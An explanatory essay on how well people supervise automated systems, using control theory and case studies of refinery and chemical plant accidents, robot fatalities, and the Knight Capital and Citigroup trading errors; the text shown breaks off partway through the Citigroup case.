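# Do humans reliably supervise automated systems? Evidence from manufacturing and algorithmic trading

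## What does supervising an automated system involve?

Supervisory control is an arrangement in which a machine does the work and a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes when needed. Oil refineries, power stations, car factories and the trading desks of large financial firms all run this way. *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines the machine's part, automation, as a device independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. The person's part is harder to define. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) describes someone who interprets events with a computer's help and gives the computer subgoals, which it then pursues automatically. Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, likened the lower-level machines to "closely-watched and frequently reprogrammed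 robots".

A storage tank at a chemical plant is a simple example of an automated system. A sensor measures the level of the liquid. A controller, which is a small computer, compares that reading with the level the operator has set and opens or closes the inlet valve to reduce the difference. The cycle then repeats with a new reading. Engineers call this a control loop, and a large plant has hundreds of them. The operator sits in a separate control room and monitors the tank only through a display of numbers, trend lines and coloured symbols. If the sensor sticks, the display keeps showing the old level even after the real level changes.

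Two further devices, the alarm and the trip, matter when the control loop fails. According to *Getting the most from your safety alarms* (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, 2016), the International Society of Automation, a professional body, defines an alarm as a sound or light signalling a malfunction or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A trip is an automatic shutdown that starts when a measured value passes a set point. A high-pressure trip, for example, may close a valve before the pressure reaches the vessel's design limit. According to the *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) of PTQ, a refining trade magazine, the trip system must share no sensors, logic or valves with the ordinary control system, since a single fault could otherwise disable both. The usual order of defence is control loop, then alarm and operator, then trip, so the operator has to step in after the control loop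 fails and before the trip starts.

### Four steps and a time limit

Sheridan's 1984 list of the supervisor's jobs includes planning, giving commands, monitoring, discovering failures, intervening, and learning from experience. A similar list in Sheridan's *Automation* makes diagnosing problems a separate job. Once something has gone wrong, the supervisor has to detect the fault, diagnose it, decide what to do, and act. The process engineers Akintoye and Harrow use almost the same sequence in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (2016) to work out how long an operator needs to respond to an alarm.

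Any of these steps can fail even when the others go well. An operator may see the level rising but wrongly conclude that the sensor is broken. Another may know that the inlet valve has stuck but hesitate because stopping the flow means shutting down the unit upstream and losing a day's production. A third may make the right decision but find that the hand valve has seized.

Researchers on AI have arrived at similar requirements, although *Keeping an eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says the field still has no common understanding of human oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes oversight as effective when people can detect faulty outputs and intervene appropriately to prevent harm. Drawing on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, it says these people must have the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise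 the risk, control over their own conduct (which someone exhausted or drunk lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly.

All of this has to happen before the damage does. Supervision can prevent a harm only if

*time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < time the fault needs to do the harm.*

Process engineers call the right-hand side the process safety time, but they measure it from two different starting points. The standard definition, which EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* reproduces from an international safety standard, counts from the failure to the hazardous event. Akintoye and Harrow's working formula counts from the alarm instead, dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the value at which the hazard occurs by the rate at which the measured value is changing.

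Suppose a tank is 10 metres tall and holds 7.6 metres of solvent when its inlet valve sticks open. The level rises 4 centimetres a minute, so the tank will overflow in an hour if nobody intervenes. The alarm sounds at 8.4 metres, 20 minutes after the valve sticks, which leaves the operator 40 minutes to stop the flow. The operator notices the alarm within a minute, spends seven minutes checking a second gauge and phoning a colleague on site, takes two minutes to decide, and waits eight minutes while the colleague walks to the tank and closes a hand valve. The response takes 18 minutes, so the tank does not overflow.

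Now suppose the alarm has failed and the operator happens to notice the level 45 minutes after the valve stuck. Diagnosis, decision and action still take 17 minutes, but the tank will overflow in 15. The operator is as competent and as fast as before, but noticed the problem too late to prevent the overflow.

Engineers want a margin because real responses vary. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, recommends that the longest response a plant allows take no more than half the process safety time. He also recommends that operators have more than 5 minutes to respond from the control room, or more than 10 if someone must go out into the plant, and that they be out of harm's way by the end. Akintoye and Harrow apply a stricter guideline from EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, under which a safety alarm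 can count as protection only if operators have roughly 20 to 30 minutes to respond. These are practitioners' rules of thumb, and the gap between them suggests little agreement on what an ordinary operator can do in ten minutes.

The choice of rule affects real designs. Akintoye and Harrow simulated faults in a distillation column at a para-xylene plant. In one, they closed the refrigerant valve on a condenser and tracked the temperature at a compressor outlet as it rose from its normal 62°C, past an alarm setting of 80°C, towards a limit of 120°C. In another, they blocked the vapour outlet at the top of the column and tracked the pressure. The time available in every scenario they reported was well below the 20 to 30 minutes, so they concluded that an alarm with an operator behind it was not an effective safety layer for those faults. This conclusion follows from the speed of the process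 and doesn't assume any fault in the operator.

### The same steps at trading speed

In trading, an order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity, such as 100 shares, often with a limit on the price. A fund that wants 500,000 shares seldom sends the whole order to an exchange at once, because such a large purchase would raise the price it pays. Its broker records the full amount as a parent order, and a program splits it into child orders of perhaps a few hundred shares each and sends them over several hours. A program that chooses the timing, size or price of orders is a trading algorithm, and one that picks the exchange for each child order is an order router.

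A firm's position is what it holds as a result of its trades. When a share's price rises, a firm that owns 10,000 shares gains, while a firm that has sold 10,000 borrowed shares loses because it must buy them back later. Traders can also take positions through futures, which are binding agreements to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. Many futures follow a share index, so a single order can amount to a bet on the whole stock market.

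An order router with a software fault might buy 100 shares at the price sellers are asking, immediately sell them at the slightly lower price buyers are offering, and repeat this 400 times a second. If the gap between the two prices is 5 cents, each round trip loses $5 and the firm loses $2,000 every second. If a trader takes 30 seconds to notice an odd figure on the screen, three minutes to find the program responsible, one minute to get permission to stop it, and 30 seconds to stop it, the fault runs for five minutes. That would be a quick response in a chemical plant, but the trading firm would have lost $600,000.

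Unlike the tank, the router does damage from its first trade, so a human supervisor can limit the loss but not prevent it. The stuck valve does no damage until the solvent reaches the rim, so a response at minute 59 is as good as one at minute 10. To apply the time condition to the router, the firm must decide how large a loss it can bear. If the limit is $100,000, the firm has 50 seconds, but a trader needs a minute to stop the router, even without first diagnosing the fault or getting permission.

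Stopping the system may not end the problem either. If the fault had made the router buy without selling, the firm would be left with a large position whose value moves with the market, and someone would have to decide how to sell it. Among physical systems, a pump can usually be stopped safely, but an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is best known for arguing that automation can leave people with the tasks they are least prepared for. It also distinguishes between failures by how quickly they develop. The paper argues that manual shutdown is workable when operators can leave the process for several minutes while they work out what is happening. It argues that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable,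 they should not build the process.

### Approving an action and interrupting one

The phrase "a human in charge" covers two different jobs. In one, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. In the other, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and may interrupt. Engineers place both on a scale of levels of automation, which goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) gives the ten-level version in common use, roughly as follows.

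| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
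| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no human part |

If the supervisor does not respond, a level 5 system does not act, but a level 6 system does. A five-level scale by Endsley and Kiris, summarised by MITRE, an American research organisation, makes the same distinction between a mode in which the human must agree before the system acts and one in which the human can only veto the action.

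Having the machine wait for a person's approval removes the time problem only where waiting is harmless. If a computer detects the rising tank but needs permission to close the valve, the solvent keeps rising until somebody answers. Volume also limits approval, since nobody can read 400 orders a second. A trader can instead approve the parent order in the morning and let the algorithm send the child orders without further approval, which puts one desk at two different levels at once.

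A single number describes few real systems because most are mixtures of this kind. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. At the solvent tank, a sensor gathers the information automatically, an alarm does part of the analysis, and people choose the response and turn the valve. Even where people make the decisions and carry them out, they may depend entirely on automation for what they know about the plant, as happened when the sensor stuck.

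Cummings reports the criticism that such scales focus on dividing up authority and neglect how people and computers might collaborate. She defends them as a common language for designers and accepts that they were never rigid design rules. The scales are also limited as evidence about supervision, because a level describes only what the design permits a person to do. A system can be rated level 5 even if its supervisor approves every request without reading it.

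### Counting misses and false alarms

The reliability of supervision is the share of real faults that the supervisor catches in time. If a plant has ten dangerous faults in a year and its operators stop nine before any harm occurs, supervision is 90% reliable. A fault that an operator spots only after a tank has overflowed counts as a miss. Safety engineers usually quote the opposite figure, the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safeguard does not work when it is needed.

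An operator can easily raise this share by stopping the plant too often. The same plant might also produce 2,000 harmless disturbances a year, such as a flickering sensor or a brief surge. One operator might catch nine of the ten real faults and stop the plant for 20 of the harmless disturbances, while a more nervous colleague catches all ten and stops it for 400. The colleague's reliability is perfect, but only 10 of the 410 shutdowns, about one in forty, were for real faults. No company would run a plant like that for long. A false alarm, meaning a warning when nothing is wrong, interrupts production and takes up attention, and shutting down and restarting can be dangerous.

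Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people detect faults, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check the outputs of AI. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell a real fault from a harmless disturbance, from response bias, which is how readily they call something a fault. A manager who orders staff to be more careful may change only their bias, so that they miss fewer faults but raise more false alarms. Improving their sensitivity would reduce misses without adding false alarms, and it generally takes better information, better training or more time.

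False alarms also explain why companies rely on a person when an automatic trip would be faster. Bridges says the main attraction of using a human response as a safeguard is that a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. In his troubleshooting guides, he instructs operators to decide whether the alarm is real. However, making that judgement leaves the operator less time to find the cause and close the valve.

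## What happened when operators had to rescue automated plants?

On 24 July 1994, operators at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven, in Wales, had about five hours to find a stuck valve, at least ten times the 20 to 30 minutes in EEMUA's guideline. They did not find the valve, and part of the refinery exploded.

The explosion happened in the catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into the lighter hydrocarbons used in petrol. One of its columns, the debutaniser, separates butane and other light gases from the petrol, which leaves through a valve at the bottom. When the pressure in the column gets too high, relief valves release its contents into the flare system, a network of pipes that leads to a tall stack where the gas burns. The flare cannot handle a rush of liquid, so the pipes first pass through the flare knock-out drum, a vessel where liquid settles out and pumps remove it.

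### Five hours with a stuck valve

According to the accident database of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, a thunderstorm passed over the refinery between 7:20 and 9:00 that morning and cut the power for 0.4 seconds. Pumps and coolers tripped repeatedly, and lightning ignited vapour escaping from the crude oil column. Staff shut down the crude unit and, over the morning, all the other process units except the cracking unit.

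That unit had lost its feed at 7:47 and regained it by 8:00. Liquid levels fell during the gap, and the control loops correctly closed valves to hold the remaining liquid. The debutaniser's outlet valve should have reopened when the feed returned, but it stayed shut. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the accident. Its short summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, confirms that the control system showed the valve as open. Many control systems display the position that the controller has ordered, so the display is wrong whenever a valve jams.

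Liquid could not leave the column, but pumps kept pushing more in. The column filled, the pressure rose, and the relief valves opened. The operators could see the pressure and, according to HSE's full report of 1997, tried to lower it by opening other routes out of the column. This moved the liquid elsewhere in the unit but did not stop the inflow. The unit's wet gas compressor, which compresses light gases so that the plant can recover them, then shut down, and that gas went to the flare instead. The operators spent part of the remaining time trying to restart the compressor.

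The flare drum overfilled. Liquid entered its outlet pipe, which was designed only for gas and had corroded thin, and the pipe broke at a bend. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, and about 30 seconds later a heater 110 metres away ignited the cloud. Twenty-six people were injured, none seriously, partly because few employees work at the site on a Sunday. Marsh (2020), in *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture*, a summary for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, puts the cost at $154 million and says the refinery took 18 weeks to return to full capacity.

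The operators knew all morning that the unit was in trouble, but their first failure was in diagnosing the cause. They treated the high pressure as the problem, when the cause was liquid with no way out. Comparing two flows would have revealed it. If 100 tonnes an hour go into a column and almost nothing reaches the next one, either the column is filling or a flow meter is wrong, whatever the display shows for the valve in between. But the operators' screens had no overview that showed such figures side by side, and HSE lists this among the technical failures. The lessons in the Joint Research Centre's entry include training staff to make these comparisons themselves. Even a comparison might not have made the answer obvious, because tests after the accident showed that several of the instruments involved needed maintenance, and an operator who found two readings in conflict would have had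 to guess which one to believe.

The operators could have prevented the explosion without a correct diagnosis. Shutting the unit down would have stopped the inflow whatever the cause, and HSE counts the attempts to keep it running among the failures. The operators therefore got the decision wrong as well as the diagnosis, and the decision was arguably easier, since hours of unexplained pressure are themselves a reason to stop. The case for stopping is clearer in hindsight. The storm plausibly explained each new disturbance that morning, and the Joint Research Centre reports that the operators' training had not prepared them for an upset that went on for hours. It recommends guidance on when to start a shutdown. Without such guidance, operators have to find the cause before they can justify stopping production.

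### 275 alarms in under 11 minutes

According to HSE's full report, the control system had about 2,040 configured alarms, 87% of them high priority. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. Engineers call this an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. Even if the two had split the work perfectly, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm, while the operator of the solvent tank described earlier needed seven minutes to diagnose one.

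Alarm priorities are supposed to tell operators which alarms can wait. At Milford Haven, roughly 1,775 alarms were ranked high priority, so the ranking marked only about one alarm in eight as less urgent. The accident later became a standard example in industry guidance on alarm design.

About 25 minutes before the explosion, one of the alarms gave a direct warning of it by signalling a high liquid level in the flare drum. As far as anyone knows, neither operator saw the alarm. The failure was in human detection, even though the sensor and the alarm both worked.

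The figure of 275 alarms, which writers on alarm design often quote, does not fully explain why the operators missed the drum alarm. It covers only the last 10.7 minutes, and the drum alarm had already been on for about 14 minutes when that period began. The operators were probably busy well before then, since Marsh describes a cascade of alarms and an overwhelmed operator. But alarms may have been arriving more slowly than one every 2.3 seconds when the drum alarm appeared, and an operator absorbed in restarting a compressor can miss an alarm even at a much lower rate.

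### An automatic safeguard that became a manual one

Seeing the drum alarm might not have been enough, because the plant's owners had changed how the flare drum was emptied three years before. In the original design, when liquid collected in the drum, pumps automatically sent it at a high rate to slops tanks, which store waste oil until the refinery can reprocess it. The pumps could empty the drum in under 30 minutes. In 1991 the owners altered the system so that the liquid went back into the process at a low rate. According to Marsh, they did this to lose less hydrocarbon and spend less on reprocessing. Someone now had to switch to high-rate pumping by hand. Otherwise, emptying the drum took more than 15 hours.

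The slower system would have been adequate on an ordinary day, when little liquid reaches the drum, and would have saved money. In an emergency, it also required operators to notice the level in the drum, remember that the pumps were set to the slow route, and change them over while dealing with the column and the compressor. Doing this within a few minutes of the alarm might have kept the drum from overfilling, depending on how fast the liquid was arriving. The old pumps would have started automatically. The Joint Research Centre notes that no recorded safety assessment of the change was available.

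The difficult tasks that Bainbridge described usually fall to people because designers cannot automate them. In this case engineers had already automated the task, but the owners handed it back to people, who would need to do it only in the kind of emergency that left them the least attention to spare.

Other parts of the cracking unit did have automatic shutdown. The Joint Research Centre lists three areas that the company had identified as critical to safety: the main reaction system, the wet gas compressor and the power recovery machinery. The debutaniser and the flare drum were not among them, so the debutaniser's last defences were the operator and the relief valves. The relief valves opened as intended, which moved the danger from the debutaniser to the flare drum.

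A similar accident happened at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, when operators overfilled a column during a startup. Storms disturb refineries often enough that many other crews must have brought their units through safely, but investigators write reports of this length about the plants that exploded. Milford Haven therefore doesn't show that operators always fail when they have to take over from automation. It does show that having plenty of time is not enough. The operators had hours, but their display gave false information about the valve, nothing on the screen drew attention to the contradiction, and they had no rule for when to stop trying.

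### People who bypassed the safeguards

Fourteen years later, at the Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, people bypassed safety devices meant to prevent the accident that followed. The main account is *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

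The unit made an insecticide called methomyl, and its liquid waste contained up to about 22% methomyl. Bayer burned this waste as boiler fuel, but first had to reduce the methomyl to about 0.5%. It did this by heating the waste in a 4,500-gallon pressure vessel called the residue treater, where the methomyl broke down. Because the breakdown releases heat and gas, the written procedure required operators to partly fill the vessel with clean solvent, heat the solvent to a minimum temperature, and only then feed in the waste. Each small addition of methomyl then breaks down as it arrives. If the vessel is cold, the methomyl accumulates, and a large quantity reacts together when the temperature rises far enough.

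The cooling system could remove the heat only while the average concentration in the vessel stayed below about 0.5%, and engineers had sized the relief system for 1% at most. Following the sequence kept the vessel within those limits.

In the summer of 2008 Bayer shut the unit down for an extended period, replaced the residue treater, and installed a new computer control system with safety interlocks. Like trips, interlocks act automatically when a measured value goes outside a set range. The board operators, who run the unit from the control room, did not have the password needed to override or change them, apparently because the designers had foreseen that a busy operator might want to switch a safeguard off.

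The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that staff departed from the written startup procedure and bypassed critical safety devices. Where the password applied, a board operator could not have bypassed the devices alone, which suggests that more than one person chose to do it and that it was not an accident. Staff were under pressure to restart, and Safety News Alert's *Pressure on production factored into fatal explosion*, a trade press account of the findings, says that the startup began before they had finished the equipment checks, the safety review and the calibration of the computer. Equipment then malfunctioned during the restart, so less methomyl crystallised out as product and much more than usual stayed dissolved in the liquid that went to the residue treater.

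On the night of 28 August, staff pumped this liquid into the vessel before anyone had filled it with solvent or heated it to the minimum temperature. At about 10:25 pm, control room staff asked two employees to find out why the pressure was rising. The vessel exploded about ten minutes later, as they approached. One died at the scene and the other in hospital 41 days later.

Someone in the control room detected the rising pressure that night, but diagnosing it was harder. Solid deposits regularly blocked this vessel's vent pipe and raised the pressure, a fairly harmless problem that workers normally fixed by going out to flush the pipe with steam. The same reading could mean a routine blockage or a runaway reaction, and people had to walk up to the vessel to find out which. They had about 10 minutes to respond, roughly Bridges's minimum for work outside the control room, and the response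 ended with them next to the vessel.

The most important failure, however, was a decision made before the pressure began to rise. Supervisors have the authority to overrule the machine, and people at Bayer used it to override a safeguard that was right. Once the vessel held far too much methomyl, the gas overwhelmed even the emergency vent, and it is doubtful that any response in the last ten minutes would have prevented the explosion.

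Operators sometimes need to override an interlock, since a broken thermometer could otherwise keep a safe plant from starting. But they can use the same override when the interlock is working correctly and the schedule is tight, and both situations look the same to them because the computer blocks the next step either way. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2017) describes one response, a recommendation that Bayer's hazard studies specifically examine the risk that people will bypass safeguards on purpose. The recommendation treats overrides as foreseeable events that engineers should plan for, as they do for stuck valves.

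Bayer's new control system had some of what the Texaco operators at Milford Haven had lacked, but a good display is of limited use to operators who are still learning it, especially if some of the readings are wrong. The screens showed a simplified picture of the process with the live status of important equipment, and board operators had helped to design them. Bayer had also installed the same make of system in a neighbouring unit in 2007, with formal training, and by the spring of 2008 the operators could run that unit proficiently. However, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists inadequate training on the methomyl unit's new system as one of the five causes of the accident, alongside equipment that nobody had tested and calibrated.

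They also had little expert help. Between 2004 and 2007 Bayer had abolished first-line supervisors, experienced people who worked the same shifts as the operators and checked their work. A technical advisor took over some of the supervisor's role but worked days. The operators could phone the advisor at any hour, and a shift leader was on site but was responsible for the whole facility. Operators had to realise they needed advice before they would phone for it, whereas a supervisor in the room might have noticed that the vessel was still cold. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board names insufficient technical expertise in the control room as a contributing factor.

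One safeguard did work, and it needed no operator. Bayer had surrounded a tank about 70 feet from the residue treater with a blanket of steel rope. The tank could hold about 37,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Debris from the explosion hit the blanket but did not damage the tank, and the blanket also shielded the tank from the heat of a fire that burned for more than four hours. As a precaution, the county's emergency director advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

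### Deaths involving industrial robots

Large explosions are rare, and each has its own history. Factory robots seem to offer a bigger sample, because they work automatically, people step in when they stop, and official records list the people they kill. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) confirmed 41 deaths in 26 years by searching a national census of fatal work injuries for terms such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then reading the descriptions.

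In 32 of these cases (78%), the description says that the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power. In 24 cases (59%), it mentions that someone was maintaining the robot. Seventeen of those 24 descriptions specify the type of maintenance, which in 12 cases was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Automated lines need small jobs like these all the time. A part gets stuck or a sensor gets dirty, the machine stops, someone goes in to fix it, and the machine starts again.

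Three cases Layne describes closely follow this pattern. One worker was on top of a robot looking for maintenance tools when the moulding machine it served began its next cycle. Another was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it reactivated and crushed the worker. A third person accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform moved.

In such accidents, supervision fails at the action step. Somebody has noticed the stoppage and often knows the cause, but the repair puts a person within reach of a machine that still has power. For traditional robots, Layne recommends enforcing the guarded area around them and locking the power off before any non-routine work, so that the robot cannot restart while someone is inside.

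Experience does not seem to protect people reliably. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) examines the death of a die-casting operator in July 1984. He had 15 years of experience, and many at the company considered him among the most adept at working with its two robots. One of them pinned him against a safety pole. Layne, describing what appears to be the same accident, says he had entered the robot's cell without first shutting off the power. Familiarity may make people more willing to do this, but a single case is not enough to show that it does.

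The totals are uncertain. Official injury codes have no separate category for robots, so the count depends on which words a researcher searches for. EHS Today, a trade magazine, reported that researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the US agency where Layne works, had earlier identified at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. That is about 50% more than Layne found over a slightly longer period, and Layne thinks his search probably missed some. The share of death descriptions that mention maintenance rose from 42% in the first 13 years to 73% in the last 13, but the descriptions also became longer and more detailed, so the rise may only reflect better record-keeping.

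Even perfect records of this kind would reveal little about supervision, because they omit most of what a supervisor does. If a robot welds car doors in the wrong place for a whole shift, someone has clearly missed a fault, but the census doesn't record it because nobody is injured. The census also omits successful interventions. A dozen deaths would mean the job is very safe if workers cleared ten million jams in those 26 years, and very dangerous if they cleared ten thousand, but nobody has counted the jams.

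The number of robots is a poor basis for judging whether people became more careful. Worldwide installations rose from about 50,000 a year in 1993 to about 400,000 in 2017, while Layne found 19 American deaths in the first half of his study period and 22 in the second. Deaths per robot may well have fallen. But the installation figures are worldwide, and any improvement could have come from better fences as easily as from more careful people.

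Records of non-fatal injuries also seldom show whether anyone was supposed to be watching the robot. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 accidents in severe injury reports that employers filed with the US safety regulator between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of them, which caused mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots, and the fractures were mostly to the legs and feet.

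In 1979 a robot arm that retrieved parts at a car plant struck and killed a worker, in what Layne identifies as the first robot-related death in the United States. The robot kept working, and no one found the body for another 30 minutes.

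## What happened when trading firms had to stop their own algorithms?

On 1 August 2012, a fault in an order router cost Knight Capital, a stockbroker in New Jersey, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight lost about $170,000 a second, 85 times the rate of the imaginary router described earlier. People at the firm could see within minutes that something was wrong, but the router had traded 397 million shares by the time it stopped.

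Knight was a large, experienced firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, for itself and its customers. The main account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Because the order sets out a case against a company, it describes the missing controls in detail but contains little about what individual employees were thinking.

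### The eighth server

Knight's router, SMARS, ran on eight servers. It split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code so its customers could take part. Each eligible order would carry a flag, a yes-or-no marker that triggered the new code in SMARS.

The flag had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never removed from the servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to a different part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. If activated after that change, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders even after the parent order was complete,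 but the fault did no harm while the function was inactive.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July and meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. From then on, the same flag started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. If a customer wanted 500 shares, any of the seven would buy 500 and stop, while the eighth would keep buying after 500 as if it had bought none.

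### What Knight's staff could see

The first signs came before the market opened at 9:30. Some eligible orders arrived early for pre-market trading. From about 8:01 until the open, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the recipients generally did not read them when they arrived.

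The SEC argues that a procedure for monitoring these e-mails could have prevented the loss, which is plausible because 89 minutes is far longer than the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA's guideline allows a plant operator. But the e-mails described an error in a function that Knight had retired nine years earlier, and a reader would have had to know this and wonder why the router was trying to use it. The e-mails might have been more useful after 9:30, when staff were searching for the cause of a fault they already knew about, but nobody used them for that either.

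Senior staff quickly noticed large positions building up when the market opened. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, reports that some employees sent alarmed messages to managers, and that the exchange's chief executive said the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening bell.

Senior staff at Knight saw the positions on a monitoring tool called PMON, which made it hard to judge how serious they were. PMON showed what the firm held but not its limits, so anyone using it had to know the limits already. It produced no automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate that morning.

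Most of the unwanted trades went into an account that held positions Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others. On average, the combined position grew by nearly $2.5 million a second, so a hard limit (one that blocks an action outright) might have stopped the router within seconds. The position may have grown more slowly at first, but even at a tenth of the average rate, it would have reached $2 million in under ten seconds.

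The account also made diagnosis harder because it collected unmatched trades from several sources. Staff could see that it was filling up but could not quickly tell which system was responsible. Comparing the orders that entered SMARS with those that left it would have identified SMARS as the source, since 212 customer orders went through the faulty code and produced about 4 million trades, nearly 19,000 for each order. Knight had no control that made this comparison, a gap much like the one on the operators' screens at Milford Haven. Another part of Knight's order system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to SMARS.

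### A repair that spread the fault

Knight had no procedure for such an incident and relied mainly on its technology staff, who tried to find and fix the problem while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse because orders were still arriving with the flag set, and without the new code the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too.

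The SEC does not explain why they did this, but the staff probably suspected the new software because the trouble had begun on its first morning. Going back to the last version that worked is a common remedy, and it would probably have been the right one if the new code had been at fault. The staff were wrong about the cause, and they tried this remedy while the system was losing millions of dollars a minute.

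The SEC does not say when this step happened, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from it. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that trading in all stocks on the New York exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. It peaked at 9:58, at about six times the usual level, and was nearly back to normal by 10:15. A fault that spread from one server to eight would produce such a rise, but other causes might too.

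Disconnecting the router would have worked whatever the cause, just as shutting down the cracking unit would have at Milford Haven. Traders who spoke to Silver-Greenberg and colleagues were baffled that Knight had not done it. They said firms like Knight normally had a kill switch, a control that stops an automated system or cancels all its outstanding orders at once. One former high-speed trader said even a delay of a minute or two would have surprised him.

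It is unclear from the accounts whether Knight had a switch to stop SMARS quickly and hesitated to use it, or had no such switch. The SEC found that technology staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without that guidance, an engineer would have had to decide on the spot whether to cut off a router that carried at least 1% of all US share trading, including customers' legitimate orders. Disconnecting it would have been expensive on a normal day. When Knight was losing $10 million a minute, it was clearly cheaper than leaving the router running, but staff had no reliable figure for the loss while it was happening.

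The loss per minute is an average calculated afterwards. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) reported the firm's first estimate and said that most of the loss seemed to come when Knight sold the stock it had bought by accident. The router's buying had pushed prices up and its selling had pushed them down. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while the router accounted for more than half of all trading. Knight then had to reverse these trades at worse prices. Its total loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion position.

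Stopping the router earlier would therefore have saved money mainly because the firm would have had a smaller position to close. At the average rate of loss, the firm would still have lost about $51 million if it had stopped the router after five minutes.

Knight Capital (2012) later put the loss at $461.1 million, including related costs, compared with revenue of $289 million in the previous quarter. The firm survived by selling $400 million of new shares within days, and merged with a rival, GETCO, the following year.

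### A basket worth $444 billion

At Citigroup's London trading arm, a trader gave the wrong instruction to an algorithm that worked as designed. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, the trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Two regulators fined the firm a total of about £62 million: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that checks whether large financial firms are sound. Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings, according to an FCA summary (2024).

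The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the mistake happened. A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader planned to offset part of Citigroup's risk by selling a group of European shares together, known as a basket. A spreadsheet tool that could have worked out the basket was unavailable, so the trader used the order system directly. It had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

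The trader did check the total. One field on the screen normally showed the basket's value, calculated as the number of units times the index's closing price from the previous day. The price data was missing that morning, so the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Like the valve display at Milford Haven, the field showed the user's own instruction. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

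At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings. Only the first 18 were visible, and reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 warnings about hard limits and 646 about soft limits, which a user can override. One soft limit, of $100 million, applied to the total value of the basket, but its warning was at the bottom of the list and gave no total, only a message that the value could not be found because of a lack of market data.

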